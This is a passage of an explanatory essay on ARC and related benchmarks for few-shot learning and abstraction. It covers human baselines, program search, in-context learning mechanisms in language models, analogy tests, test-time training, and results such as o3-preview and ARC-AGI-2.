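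Individual scores varied widely. About a third of the people who worked on evaluation tasks solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of them left before finishing. Counting the tasks they skipped as failures lowers the average over three attempts to 55.9%, and counting them as solved raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues marked only the first test grid of each task, which made the few tasks with more than one test grid slightly easier.

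Participants in another experiment scored higher because the conditions were easier. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave each participant the same 75 training tasks, in all of which the grid stays the same size. They first tested 40 people from a university job board, whom an experimenter supervised over video. They then repeated the experiment with online workers aged 18 to 35, who earned a bonus for each correct answer, and dropped those who had solved ten tasks or fewer.

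| Who | Tasks | Solved in three attempts | Solved in two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 supervised participants (Ahn and colleagues) | 75 selected training tasks | about 90% | not given |
| 220 online workers (Ahn and colleagues) | the same 75 | about 80% | not given |
| 783 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 training tasks | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| 946 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 public evaluation tasks | 64.2% | 60.2% |

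A "human level" of 98% or 60% is therefore defensible, depending on whether the comparison is with the two testers or the average online worker. A machine that solved 70% of the public evaluation tasks in two attempts would be ten points ahead of the average worker but far behind either tester. Some of the gap between testers and workers may come from the puzzles, since the testers worked on hidden tasks and the workers on public ones. The ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85%, well above the average worker and well below the testers.

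LeGris and colleagues warn that their average is not a fixed measure of human ability, because it would change with the participants chosen, their pay and the time pressure. They give more weight to their finding that 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one participant. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but using it as a standard would compare a single machine with the combined results of about ten people per task, who had up to thirty attempts between them.

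### Searching for the rule, 2020 to 2023

Chollet expected a public competition to soon reveal any shortcuts in ARC. The first ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later version of the test, 913 teams competed for $20,000 in prizes. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, won with a program that used no machine learning and solved 20.6% of the hidden tasks.

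It was a form of program synthesis. Wind wrote 142 functions by hand, each of which takes a grid and returns a changed one. Given a new task, the program worked roughly like this:

1. It applied the functions to the input grids, then applied more functions to the results, in chains of up to four.
2. It stored every grid that came out, along with a record of how it had got there.
3. It looked for stored pieces that, put together, came as close as possible to the example outputs.
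4. It ran the same functions on the test grid and submitted what they produced.

For the first section's invented puzzle, "keep the topmost shape", a program of this kind might find a chain of operations that splits the grid into shapes, picks the highest and places it on an empty grid. It needs only the puzzle's two examples if its author has already written functions for "shape" and "highest". The second-place team also combined hand-written operations, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters its more successful candidates, and solved 18.7% of the puzzles.

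Three years later, the best systems still scored only about 30%, according to Chollet's 2023 slides, and they reached that score by combining earlier program searches. Lab42, another contest organiser, ran competitions in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes.

Much of the delay comes from how quickly the search grows. With 142 functions, there are about 400 million possible chains of four and about 58 billion chains of five, because each extra step multiplies the number of chains by 142. An author can shorten the chains by writing more functions, but each addition gives the program more to try at every step. If a task depends on an idea the author never thought of, the program has to build it from the functions it has, and the chain required is often too long for it to find.

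Neural networks had the opposite problem. They could in principle learn ideas that nobody had written down, but each task had a different rule and only about three examples to learn it from. One attempt trained a small classifier for each task that involved cropping a grid, and solved 7% of the hidden tasks. Language models scored between 5% and 10% in 2023 when researchers simply put the puzzle in the prompt. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the later competitions, says that limits on guesses and computing power also kept the test hard. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when teams began to adjust pretrained networks using each puzzle's examples.

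Wind's win complicates the use of ARC as a measure of intelligence. Chollet observed that Wind's functions had a lot of prior knowledge written into them. The 2019 formula puts that knowledge in the denominator, but the competition score does not adjust for it. The 20.6% therefore partly reflects skill that a programmer built in beforehand, which the test was meant to prevent, although such a low winning score suggests that ARC made this difficult.

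### Objections to the definition

An adult brings much more to an ARC puzzle than the four kinds of core knowledge, and a developer can build more than that into a machine too. Chollet argued in 2019 that fully measuring priors is generally impractical, so a test's designer should state which priors it assumes and choose ones that all people have. Developers then at least know which priors the puzzles can require. This is a sensible rule for writing puzzles, but it doesn't limit what a solver brings, so it can't ensure that a person and a machine start with equal priors.

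Language models made the difficulty worse. Chollet conceded in 2023 that ARC had been designed without anticipating solvers trained on the whole Internet, where the public tasks and their solutions were available in text form. The hidden tasks protect against memorised answers, but not against a model that has seen many similar puzzles. How far such training should count as experience is a separate dispute. By 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well a model's knowledge covers the subject. If they are right, equal ARC scores can come from quite different abilities, which can't be told apart by the score alone.

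A related complaint is that coloured grids suit human eyes. A person sees the shapes at once, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, where two cells that touch vertically can be thirty digits apart. The model's failures may therefore come more from trouble detecting the shape than from trouble finding the rule. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* argues instead that because the puzzles arrive as simple grids, a system doesn't need the kind of shape detector that photographs require. That holds for a program like Wind's, because the programmer can write a function that picks out shapes, but it is less convincing for a model that has to find them in text. Beger and colleagues tested models on both text and images partly for this reason.

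People also seem to find the puzzles harder when they look less like ordinary scenes. LeGris and colleagues noticed that participants struggled with tasks that required laying one part of a grid over another and applying a logical rule to each pair of cells, which a computer does easily. Machines would therefore have compared better with people on a test with many such tasks, and worse on one with more falling and colliding objects.

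Chollet accepts the bias and defends it. He argues that no mind is good at every possible problem, and that human intelligence is specialised, with a strong leaning towards two-dimensional space. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple mechanical rule at finding the longest route. A measure of intelligence therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and he chose the human range because he wanted to measure humanlike intelligence. This is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that a low score can't show that a machine is bad at abstraction in general.

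*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, welcomes the definition of intelligence as efficiency of learning as a step towards something measurable. But one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to how efficiently someone acquires skills, and accepts only that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The other speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process.

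The formula gives some odd results. Suppose a retired bookkeeper and a ten-year-old learn a card game that involves a lot of adding up. The bookkeeper learns it faster, but she already knew much of what the game requires, so she has larger priors and less left to generalise. The child could easily get the higher score. This follows from Chollet's aim of setting aside what a learner already knows, but few people watching them play would call the child more intelligent. System B from the earlier example raises a more practical doubt. It ends up exactly as good as A, and someone who only needs the task done has no reason to care that B took longer to learn, unless training data is scarce or the task keeps changing.

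Chollet argues for efficiency because a system that needs little information to learn will cope when it meets something its makers did not foresee, while one that needs a lot will have to start learning again. He grants that information is only one thing a learner can use sparingly, and says a fuller measure could also include computing power, time, energy and risk.

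## 2020 to 2023: language models that learn from examples in the prompt

In 2019, most neural networks needed retraining for each new task. Even a language model that could write fluent English needed fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts the weights, before it could reliably sort film reviews into good and bad. Fine-tuning typically took thousands of examples, which made it inefficient in the sense that matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried skipping fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same general design. They put an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, kept the weights fixed, and let the model continue the text.

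The networks that learned Omniglot characters from one example were first trained on thousands of small tasks built for the purpose. Nobody built such tasks for GPT-3, but Brown and colleagues suggest that its pretraining was still a form of meta-learning, because ordinary text already contains similar tasks. A web page might have a column of sums or a list of misspelled words with their corrections, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

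GPT-3 mattered to the 2017 argument over how much to build into a machine. Steven Hansen and colleagues had proposed that networks might acquire prior knowledge through learning alone, and GPT-3 was a general-purpose network that did new tasks from a handful of examples, without hand-coded strokes, objects or relations. But it was efficient only with the examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues conceded that it was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

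### One curve from 2020

To test whether GPT-3 could learn something unfamiliar, Brown and colleagues invented tasks with distorted words. In one, a random punctuation mark or space separates the letters, and the model has to recover the word, so "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" should become "succession". In another, letters have moved from the end of the word to the front, so "lyinevitab" should become "inevitably". They made 10,000 problems of each type from common English words.

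| Task | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word whose letters have moved round | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble a word, with the first two and last two letters in place | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

One example raised GPT-3's score on the inserted-symbols task more than fivefold, and the next 99 added only about 22 points. Smaller versions of the model gained much less from the same examples. This difference was the main reason for excitement in 2020, because it suggested that larger models would be even better at learning from the prompt.

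In the last row, GPT-3 failed almost every time even with a hundred examples, while a person needs only one, such as "stcejbo = objects". This is partly because the model receives text as tokens, which here averaged about 0.7 of a word, rather than as letters. It can reverse a word only if it has learned how each token is spelled. ARC grids written as digits cause a similar difficulty.

### Copying from earlier in the prompt

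Researchers have proposed several explanations for how a network with fixed weights can learn from examples in its prompt. The most concrete one concerns parts of the network called attention heads, which are found in the layers of transformers such as GPT-3. At each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is and brings in information from the most relevant ones.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that complete a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, they make B more likely to come next. Suppose a story begins "Zora Pell rang the bell. Nobody answered, so Zora", and each name is one token. The copying takes two heads in different layers:

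1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "Pell" now carries a record that "Zora" came just before it.
2. The model reaches the second "Zora". The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds "Pell".
3. The induction head copies "Pell" forward and raises its score as the next token, so the model predicts "Pell".

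This works even if nobody called Zora Pell appeared in the training data, so the model cannot be recalling a memorised fact. Its weights contain a general procedure for copying, and the prompt supplies what to copy. This is a very simple kind of one-shot learning.

It is harder to establish whether such heads explain more than copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models, but its evidence is most direct for small ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on made-up token sequences. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still better than chance, and switching off the same number of other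 heads made little difference. The smaller models therefore needed the heads for this task, but predicting made-up sequences is very different from solving an ARC puzzle.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the length of the text it has to search, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

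Following an abstract rule takes more than copying tokens. Given "la fi la" and then "do ru", most people would continue with "do", because the third syllable repeats the first. An ordinary induction head would fail here, because it copies whatever followed "ru" earlier, and "ru" has not appeared before. In *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning in large language models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues identified heads that seem to solve this problem. Some heads in early layers represent the syllables by their roles, as A, B, A. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles, and later ones retrieve the syllable that has the role A. If this is right, some models have something like the variables that programmers wrote into earlier systems by hand.

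### Choosing a task, or fitting one

Another account treats the examples as clues to which task the prompt contains. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues set it out in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A prompt might read:

Peru: Lima; Kenya: Nairobi; Turkey: Ankara; Australia:

The first two pairs fit both "capital" and "largest city". Suppose the model's training text contained three times as many lists of capitals as lists of largest cities. The odds then start at 3 to 1 in favour of capitals, and the first two pairs don't change them. Turkey's largest city is Istanbul, so "Turkey: Ankara" might be 90 times as probable in a list of capitals as in a list of largest cities, which could still contain it by mistake. That raises the odds to 270 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, and the answer should be Canberra.

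Nobody has to program this calculation into a model. Xie and colleagues proved, for artificial text with a simple hidden structure, that a model which predicts the next token well enough will behave as if it were doing the calculation. Their account explains why two or three examples can be enough, since the examples only have to identify a task the model already knows. It therefore explains little about tasks that resemble nothing in the training data.

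A third group of researchers thinks the network may do a small amount of training while it processes the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by 3 with its output missing. A simple learner predicts w × x, where x is the input and w is a weight that starts at 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, multiplies each example's error by its input and adds the results, giving 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, w increases by 0.2 × 10 to 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

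A simplified attention head can get the same answer without storing a new weight. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each result by that example's answer and adds the products, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies the sum by 0.2 to get 6. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed this equivalence in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), and found that small transformers trained on such problems learned to do nearly the same calculation.

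This shows how a frozen network can fit a rule with numbers it has never seen. It is much less certain that language models trained on ordinary text work this way. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) compared the two processes in a real language model and found that they behaved differently. For example, the order of the examples affected them to different degrees.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested whether properties of the training data could explain why models trained on text learn from examples in the prompt. They trained networks on sequences of labelled Omniglot characters and varied how the characters were distributed. In-context learning appeared when there were many different characters and the same one tended to recur several times within a sequence. Otherwise the networks mostly memorised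 the labels in their weights. Ordinary text has both properties. It contains many rare words, and an unusual surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again a few lines later. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop in-context learning from the same data.

These accounts are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Chan and colleagues explain where the ability comes from, and induction heads are one mechanism that can result. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts describe what a model's mechanisms might compute, and a model could well perform one of these computations on a familiar task and something closer to the other on a new one.

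### Does the model only recall a task it knows?

Sceptics objected that GPT-3's pretraining had covered nearly every kind of task, so the examples in the prompt only indicated which one to do. Brown and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They thought that the ability to translate, for example, must come from pretraining, while the tasks with distorted words were more likely to be new to the model.

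In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues found strong evidence for the objection. They gave twelve models, including GPT-3, examples for tasks such as classifying text, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. A prompt might label one glowing review "negative" and the next "positive", yet accuracy barely fell. The models could evidently do these tasks already, and the examples helped mainly by indicating the kind of text and the possible labels.

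But the result does not hold for every prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in the prompt's examples, so that every positive review was labeled "negative". Small models kept answering by the labels' usual meanings, but the largest ones often followed the examples and reversed their answers too. Those models could hardly have been recalling a familiar task, because their answers contradicted what they had learned about the word "negative".

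The objection is right about much of what people called few-shot learning in 2020, but it doesn't explain all of it. The distorted words are an intermediate case. GPT-3 could remove the symbols from only 8% of them when given just an instruction, so it needed more than a reminder of the task. But it already knew the words, and it must have seen text with stray punctuation. A person solving an ARC puzzle also combines ideas she already has, and Brown and colleagues remarked that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either. It is more useful to ask how unfamiliar a combination can be before the learner fails, and analogy problems soon became the main way to test this.

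### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared a later version of GPT-3 with people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They called the tests zero-shot because the model received no solved problems first, although a typical problem contains its own example of the change to copy.

Webb and colleagues designed one test, the Digit Matrices, as a version of Raven's matrices that a text model could read. An easy problem might have the rows 1 3 5 and 2 4 6, then 3 5 and a blank, where the answer is 7. Harder problems combine up to three rules or use logical operations. GPT-3 did better on average than the 40 students. Its odds of writing the right answer were 1.88 times theirs, so if the students got half of the problems right, the model would get about 65%. The best student beat it by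 answering every problem correctly. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same problems. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the test was new, but it also did not have to pick out shapes from a picture, because the problems were written in digits.

The second test used letter-string problems like those Hofstadter and Mitchell had written for Copycat. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *iijjkkll* change to? The usual answer is *iijjkkmm*. GPT-3 again did better than the average of 57 students, mainly on the simplest problems, where only the letters differ. It could also apply the idea of a successor to words, changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot" when given the example of *abc* changing to *abd*. But its scores fell when Webb and colleagues left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", or put the problem in a full sentence.

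In the third test, the model did at least as well as people on three of four collections of word pairs. Stories were harder for it. The task was to read a story and choose which of two others was more like it. Both described similar events, but only one had the same causes and effects as the first story. The 54 students did clearly better than the model, and 15 of them made no mistakes. When the stories had different characters and settings, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing, although GPT-4 did better in a first trial.

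Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. GPT-3 proposed the intended solution, aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, only when the prompt included a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress. Once that story was no longer in the prompt, GPT-3 went back to its old answer, whereas a student who has understood the analogy can use it again a week later.

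### The shuffled alphabet

The letter strings attracted the most criticism, because the ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West argued in *Response* (2023) that Webb and colleagues' methods could not establish true zero-shot reasoning. GPT-3 did badly when Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet.

The idea of changing a task's usual conditions came from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which called the altered tasks counterfactual. Someone who understands addition can do it in base nine, though more slowly than in base ten. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance on these tasks but worse than on the originals, which suggests that some of their skill carried over and some depended on the familiar version.

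Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, applied this to letter strings more systematically. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others out of symbols. In one alphabet with two letters out of place, b and u are swapped, so it begins with a, u, c and d.

If *aucd* changes to *auce* in this alphabet, then *qrst* should change to *qrsb*, because b now follows t. Anyone who answers *qrsu* is still using the ordinary alphabet. Both people and models were given the whole alphabet.

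Across all the alphabets, people answered 75% correctly, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however many letters were out of place, but the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. Of people's wrong answers, 39% still followed a possible rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reported a larger study, with 263 participants, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added harder letter strings and found a smaller gap between people and models, because people also did badly on them. In the Digit Matrices, replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on people or models. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another cell sharply lowered the models' scores but did not affect people's. In the story test, the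 order of the answers influenced the models' choices but not people's.

GPT-3 had still impressed Mitchell to some degree. She told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that it had learned the concept of a successor, though "not perfect, not robust", and that she had seen signs of it building simple internal models of situations. The dispute was over how widely it could apply such a concept.

### Counting or analogy

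Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting through lists. If that is the obstacle, a model that can count should do well.

They gave GPT-4 shuffled-alphabet problems and a tool for writing and running short programs, which it mostly used to look up letters' positions. GPT-4 did about as well as people with the tool and much worse without it. It also usually explained the rule accurately. Of its wrong answers, 46% still followed a valid rule, which is closer to the human figure than Lewis and Mitchell had found.

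This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rules, because no training text would have contained these particular problems. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4's difficulty was counting. The plain version was instructed to give only its answer, whereas the version with the tool typically wrote out its reasoning at length. Either the tool or the written reasoning could have caused the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in the new alphabets. Many of the simple problems require little more than that, although some in Webb and colleagues' study required moving two places along the alphabet, which makes counting more important. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain why moving a blank cell should matter.

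The results therefore partly support both sides. GPT-3's score on the standard alphabet overstated how general its ability was, but a low score on the shuffled alphabet did not prove that a model lacked the concept. GPT-4 matched people's accuracy on this test when it could use code. It is less clear whether it had the same kind of concept, since people can find the letter after t without writing code.

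All of these models are now old. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared children, adults and models on letter strings in the Latin and Greek alphabets and in a list of symbols. The children and adults carried the rules over to the unfamiliar lists easily, but the models did not. Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models, which are given extra training in working through a problem before answering. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still used their 2024 scores for its comparison, but those scores can't show that the leading models of 2025 and 2026 would fail on a shuffled alphabet. ARC has much better records for models that recent.

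### Practice at combining words

Brenden Lake, who had worked on BPL, took a different approach with Marco Baroni in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They asked whether a standard transformer could learn to combine new words systematically, as people do when they learn a new verb and use it at once in all sorts of sentences. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability.

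Their test uses an invented language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. From a few examples, a participant might learn that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "lug fep" three blue circles. "Dax fep" should then mean three red circles. Other words put one colour between two others or reverse the order of two phrases, and the hardest instructions combine several of these.

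Lake and Baroni trained their network by meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). In each of 100,000 episodes, words such as "fep" had new meanings, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to interpret new instructions from that episode's examples. The weights stayed fixed during the final test, as they do when GPT-3 is prompted.

The 25 people who took the test gave the right row of circles 80.7% of the time, and MLC did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and MLC 77.8%. GPT-4 failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task.

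Lake and Baroni deliberately included humanlike mistakes in the training answers, which makes the close match in accuracy less remarkable. A version trained only on correct answers was more consistent than people. The experiment does show that an ordinary network can learn to combine words it has just been shown, without built-in symbols. This counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn if they claimed that no such network could do it.

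The network was less efficient than the participants, who had never seen the language, let alone 100,000 variations of it. They had practised with a real language since childhood, though, and Lake and Baroni suggest that this might serve a similar purpose to the network's training. The network also remained poor at kinds of generalisation that its training episodes had not covered. An adult who learned "fep" could probably still use it if musical notes replaced the circles, but the network would need new training.

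### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) to test learning from much more material than a letter-string problem contains. The solver gets a linguist's grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations, then has to translate new sentences.

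One of the researchers learned some Kalamang from the same materials to provide a human score. The test uses chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, compared with the best model scores in 2023 of 44.7 and 45.8. One learner is a weak basis for a human standard, but the comparison controls unusually well for experience with the language, since the researcher and the models all started with almost none.

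The early models could not fit the whole book into a prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 could, and its developers reported in 2024 that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

It is less certain that the models learned the grammar. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared prompts with different parts of the book and found that the translated example sentences helped much more than the explanations. In one test sentence, a model got the grammar right thanks to examples with word-by-word notes. That is still learning from examples, but the person could presumably also use a rule that the book states in words. The scoring is also flawed. Kalamang has a pronoun that can mean either "he" or "she", and a model that wrote "He/She", as a grammar book might, lost marks because the reference translation used only one.

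Llama 4 Maverick, a later model than Gemini, scored below the person in both directions when given the whole book. Meta reported in April 2025 that it scored 46.7 into English and 50.8 into Kalamang.

Other researchers have begun using the test to look for alternatives to a very long prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces the text with a compact representation that a model can load when needed. *SIEVE* (2026) tries to train the content of about 50,000 tokens of the Kalamang material into the model's weights. A model that learned Kalamang this way would still know it without the material in its prompt, as the person who studied the book presumably still knew it afterward.

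## 2024 to 2026: how the static ARC puzzles were solved

In 2024, the leading teams on ARC-AGI-1 used test-time training, which meant briefly retraining a language model on each puzzle before answering it, using only that puzzle's two or three example pairs. This raised the best score on the hidden tasks from about 30% to more than 50%. Researchers have tried something similar with far more material by training a model on the Kalamang book.

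The teams had good reason to try it. ARC Prize reports that plain prompting of a language model scored under 5%, and that a leading model fine-tuned on millions of artificial ARC puzzles scored only about 10%. Chollet said that such models learned nothing from a new puzzle because they were "basically frozen at inference time", meaning that their weights stayed fixed while in use. This was an overstatement, since a frozen model can follow some new rules from its prompt, but training on puzzles beforehand had clearly not been enough.

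### Training on the puzzle itself

Three example pairs are too few to train a network on, so the program first has to make more. It works roughly like this:

1. It hides one pair's output and treats that pair as the question, with the other pairs as examples. A puzzle with pairs A, B and C gives three small tasks, and the program knows the right answer to each.
2. It makes copies of these tasks by rotating, reflecting and recolouring all the grids in a task in the same way. A grid has eight orientations, and ten colours can swap places in 3,628,800 ways, so there is no shortage of copies.
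3. It trains the model on a sample of the copies for a short time, often by changing only a small set of added weights.
4. The model answers the real test grid, usually in several orientations and colourings. The program turns the answers back and picks one by a vote or a similar method.
5. It discards the changes to the weights before the next puzzle.

In the first section's invented puzzle, "keep the topmost shape", rotating every grid a quarter turn clockwise changes the rule to "keep the rightmost shape". A model trained on both the original and the rotated copy can't rely on one fixed rule and has to use the examples. Recolouring rules out "keep the shape with the largest number", which fits both original pairs. When blue and red are swapped, the shape kept in the first pair is made of 1s and the one removed is made of 2s, so the number rule gives the wrong answer and training pushes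 the model away from it.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on such left-out pairs improves accuracy on ARC. The ARChitects, who won that year's contest, added a method for choosing answers, which they describe in an account of their later work (ARChitects, 2025). Their model writes a grid one cell at a time, giving a probability to each possible colour. The program keeps every partly written grid whose combined probability stays above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 10% and only two cells are in doubt, each between two colours. The model gives the likelier colour 70% for one cell and 90% for the other. The four possible grids then have probabilities of 63%, 27%, 7% and 3%, and the program keeps the first two.

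It then calculates how probable each surviving grid is when the puzzle is turned or recoloured, and multiplies the results, because a correct answer should be plausible in every version. For example, one candidate might get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in three versions of the puzzle, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. The products are 0.1 and 0.018, so the first candidate is chosen even though the second scored higher in two of the three versions.

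The ARChitects solved 53.5% of the 100 hidden tasks within a twelve-hour limit, using a single graphics processor and no internet connection. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The next-best entries scored 40%. Nobody came near the 85% needed for the grand prize.

Test-time training is few-shot learning in a fairly literal sense, since the weights change in response to two or three examples. But the model had already trained on many other ARC-like puzzles, and its programmers knew that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, both would count as things the system started with.

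### Models that write programs

Johan Sokrates Wind's winning program of 2020 searched through chains of functions that he had written by hand. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt instead had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and kept those that reproduced the outputs. He scored 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Wind's functions could be combined into some 400 million chains of four, so the model got much further with far fewer guesses, presumably because it had been trained on a lot of code and could use the grids to generate likely programs.

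Running a program on the examples gives an exact check, but only of the examples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) points out that a program can reproduce every example and still get the test grid wrong. In the invented puzzle, "keep the topmost shape" and "keep the shape with the largest number" would both fit the examples.

Jeremy Berman made the search evolutionary. His system generates many candidate programs, tests them on the examples, gives the better ones back to the model to revise, and repeats. It scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 with programs written in Python. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his 2025 version, which kept the same design but replaced Python with plain English, and scored 79.6% at $8.42 a task. Some rules, such as "continue the pattern behind the grey box", are much easier to state in English than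 to program. But a language model has to carry out the instructions to check them, and it can make mistakes that a computer running Python would not.

Eric Pang stayed with Python but had his system save useful programs in a library, so it could reuse them on later puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists his result as 77.1%, at an estimated $2.56 a task. The library resembles the programmer's kind of abstraction in Chollet's textbook. It also let the system learn from one puzzle to the next, which Copycat and Wind's program never did.

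### o3-preview, December 2024

Two weeks after Berman's first result, o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, easily beat it. ARC Prize tested the model on semi-private tasks, which are unpublished but shown to commercial models during official scoring.

The cheaper setting scored 75.7% at about $200 a task, according to Berman. A second setting used 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%. If the cost rose in proportion, each task cost about $34,000, though many people can solve one in a few minutes. The higher score passed the 85% threshold, but OpenAI could not have claimed the prize because the contest requires open code that runs offline on limited hardware.

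Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He thought o3 was probably searching through possible chains of reasoning written in sentences, much as a program search looks through possible pieces of code. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not published the method. He did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected its score to drop below 30% on the next version of the test, even at the expensive setting.

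OpenAI had also trained the model on about three-quarters of the public training tasks. This broke no rule, since those tasks exist for practice, but nobody outside the company could say how much of the score depended on it.

### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, Chollet and colleagues released the next version, which kept the coloured grids, the example pairs and the two attempts but made the rules harder to work out. Many puzzles now combine several rules, or apply a rule differently depending on something else in the grid. In a puzzle like the invented one, a red border might mean "keep the topmost shape" and a blue one "keep the lowest", and the solver would have to discover both the rules and what the border does. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, 2025) presents the new set as a way to measure progress towards more general and humanlike abilities.

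The benchmark has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending its tasks to the makers' servers, so some could leak. They keep the private set on their own machine and use it to decide the contest. They also tried to make the public and hidden sets equally hard, so that a lower score on hidden tasks would suggest a system was fitted too closely to the public ones.

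Members of the public with no special training tried the puzzles. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and at least two people solved each task in the final set. ARC Prize puts the participants' average score at about 60%.

People can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 partly because of how its designers chose the tasks. A puzzle could be included whether two out of ten people solved it or two out of two did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* mentions a collection of very difficult puzzles left over from the selection. For comparing one machine with one ordinary person, 60% is a better figure than 100%.

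The new puzzles at first undid most of the progress. In May 2025, the best commercial models scored below 5%.

### Refinement loops

Scores recovered quickly, and ARC Prize (2025) attributes much of the recovery to refinement loops. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution to one task, gets feedback on it, improves it and repeats the process. Berman's and Pang's systems are clear examples. ARC Prize also counts test-time training, which refines the network's weights instead of a program.

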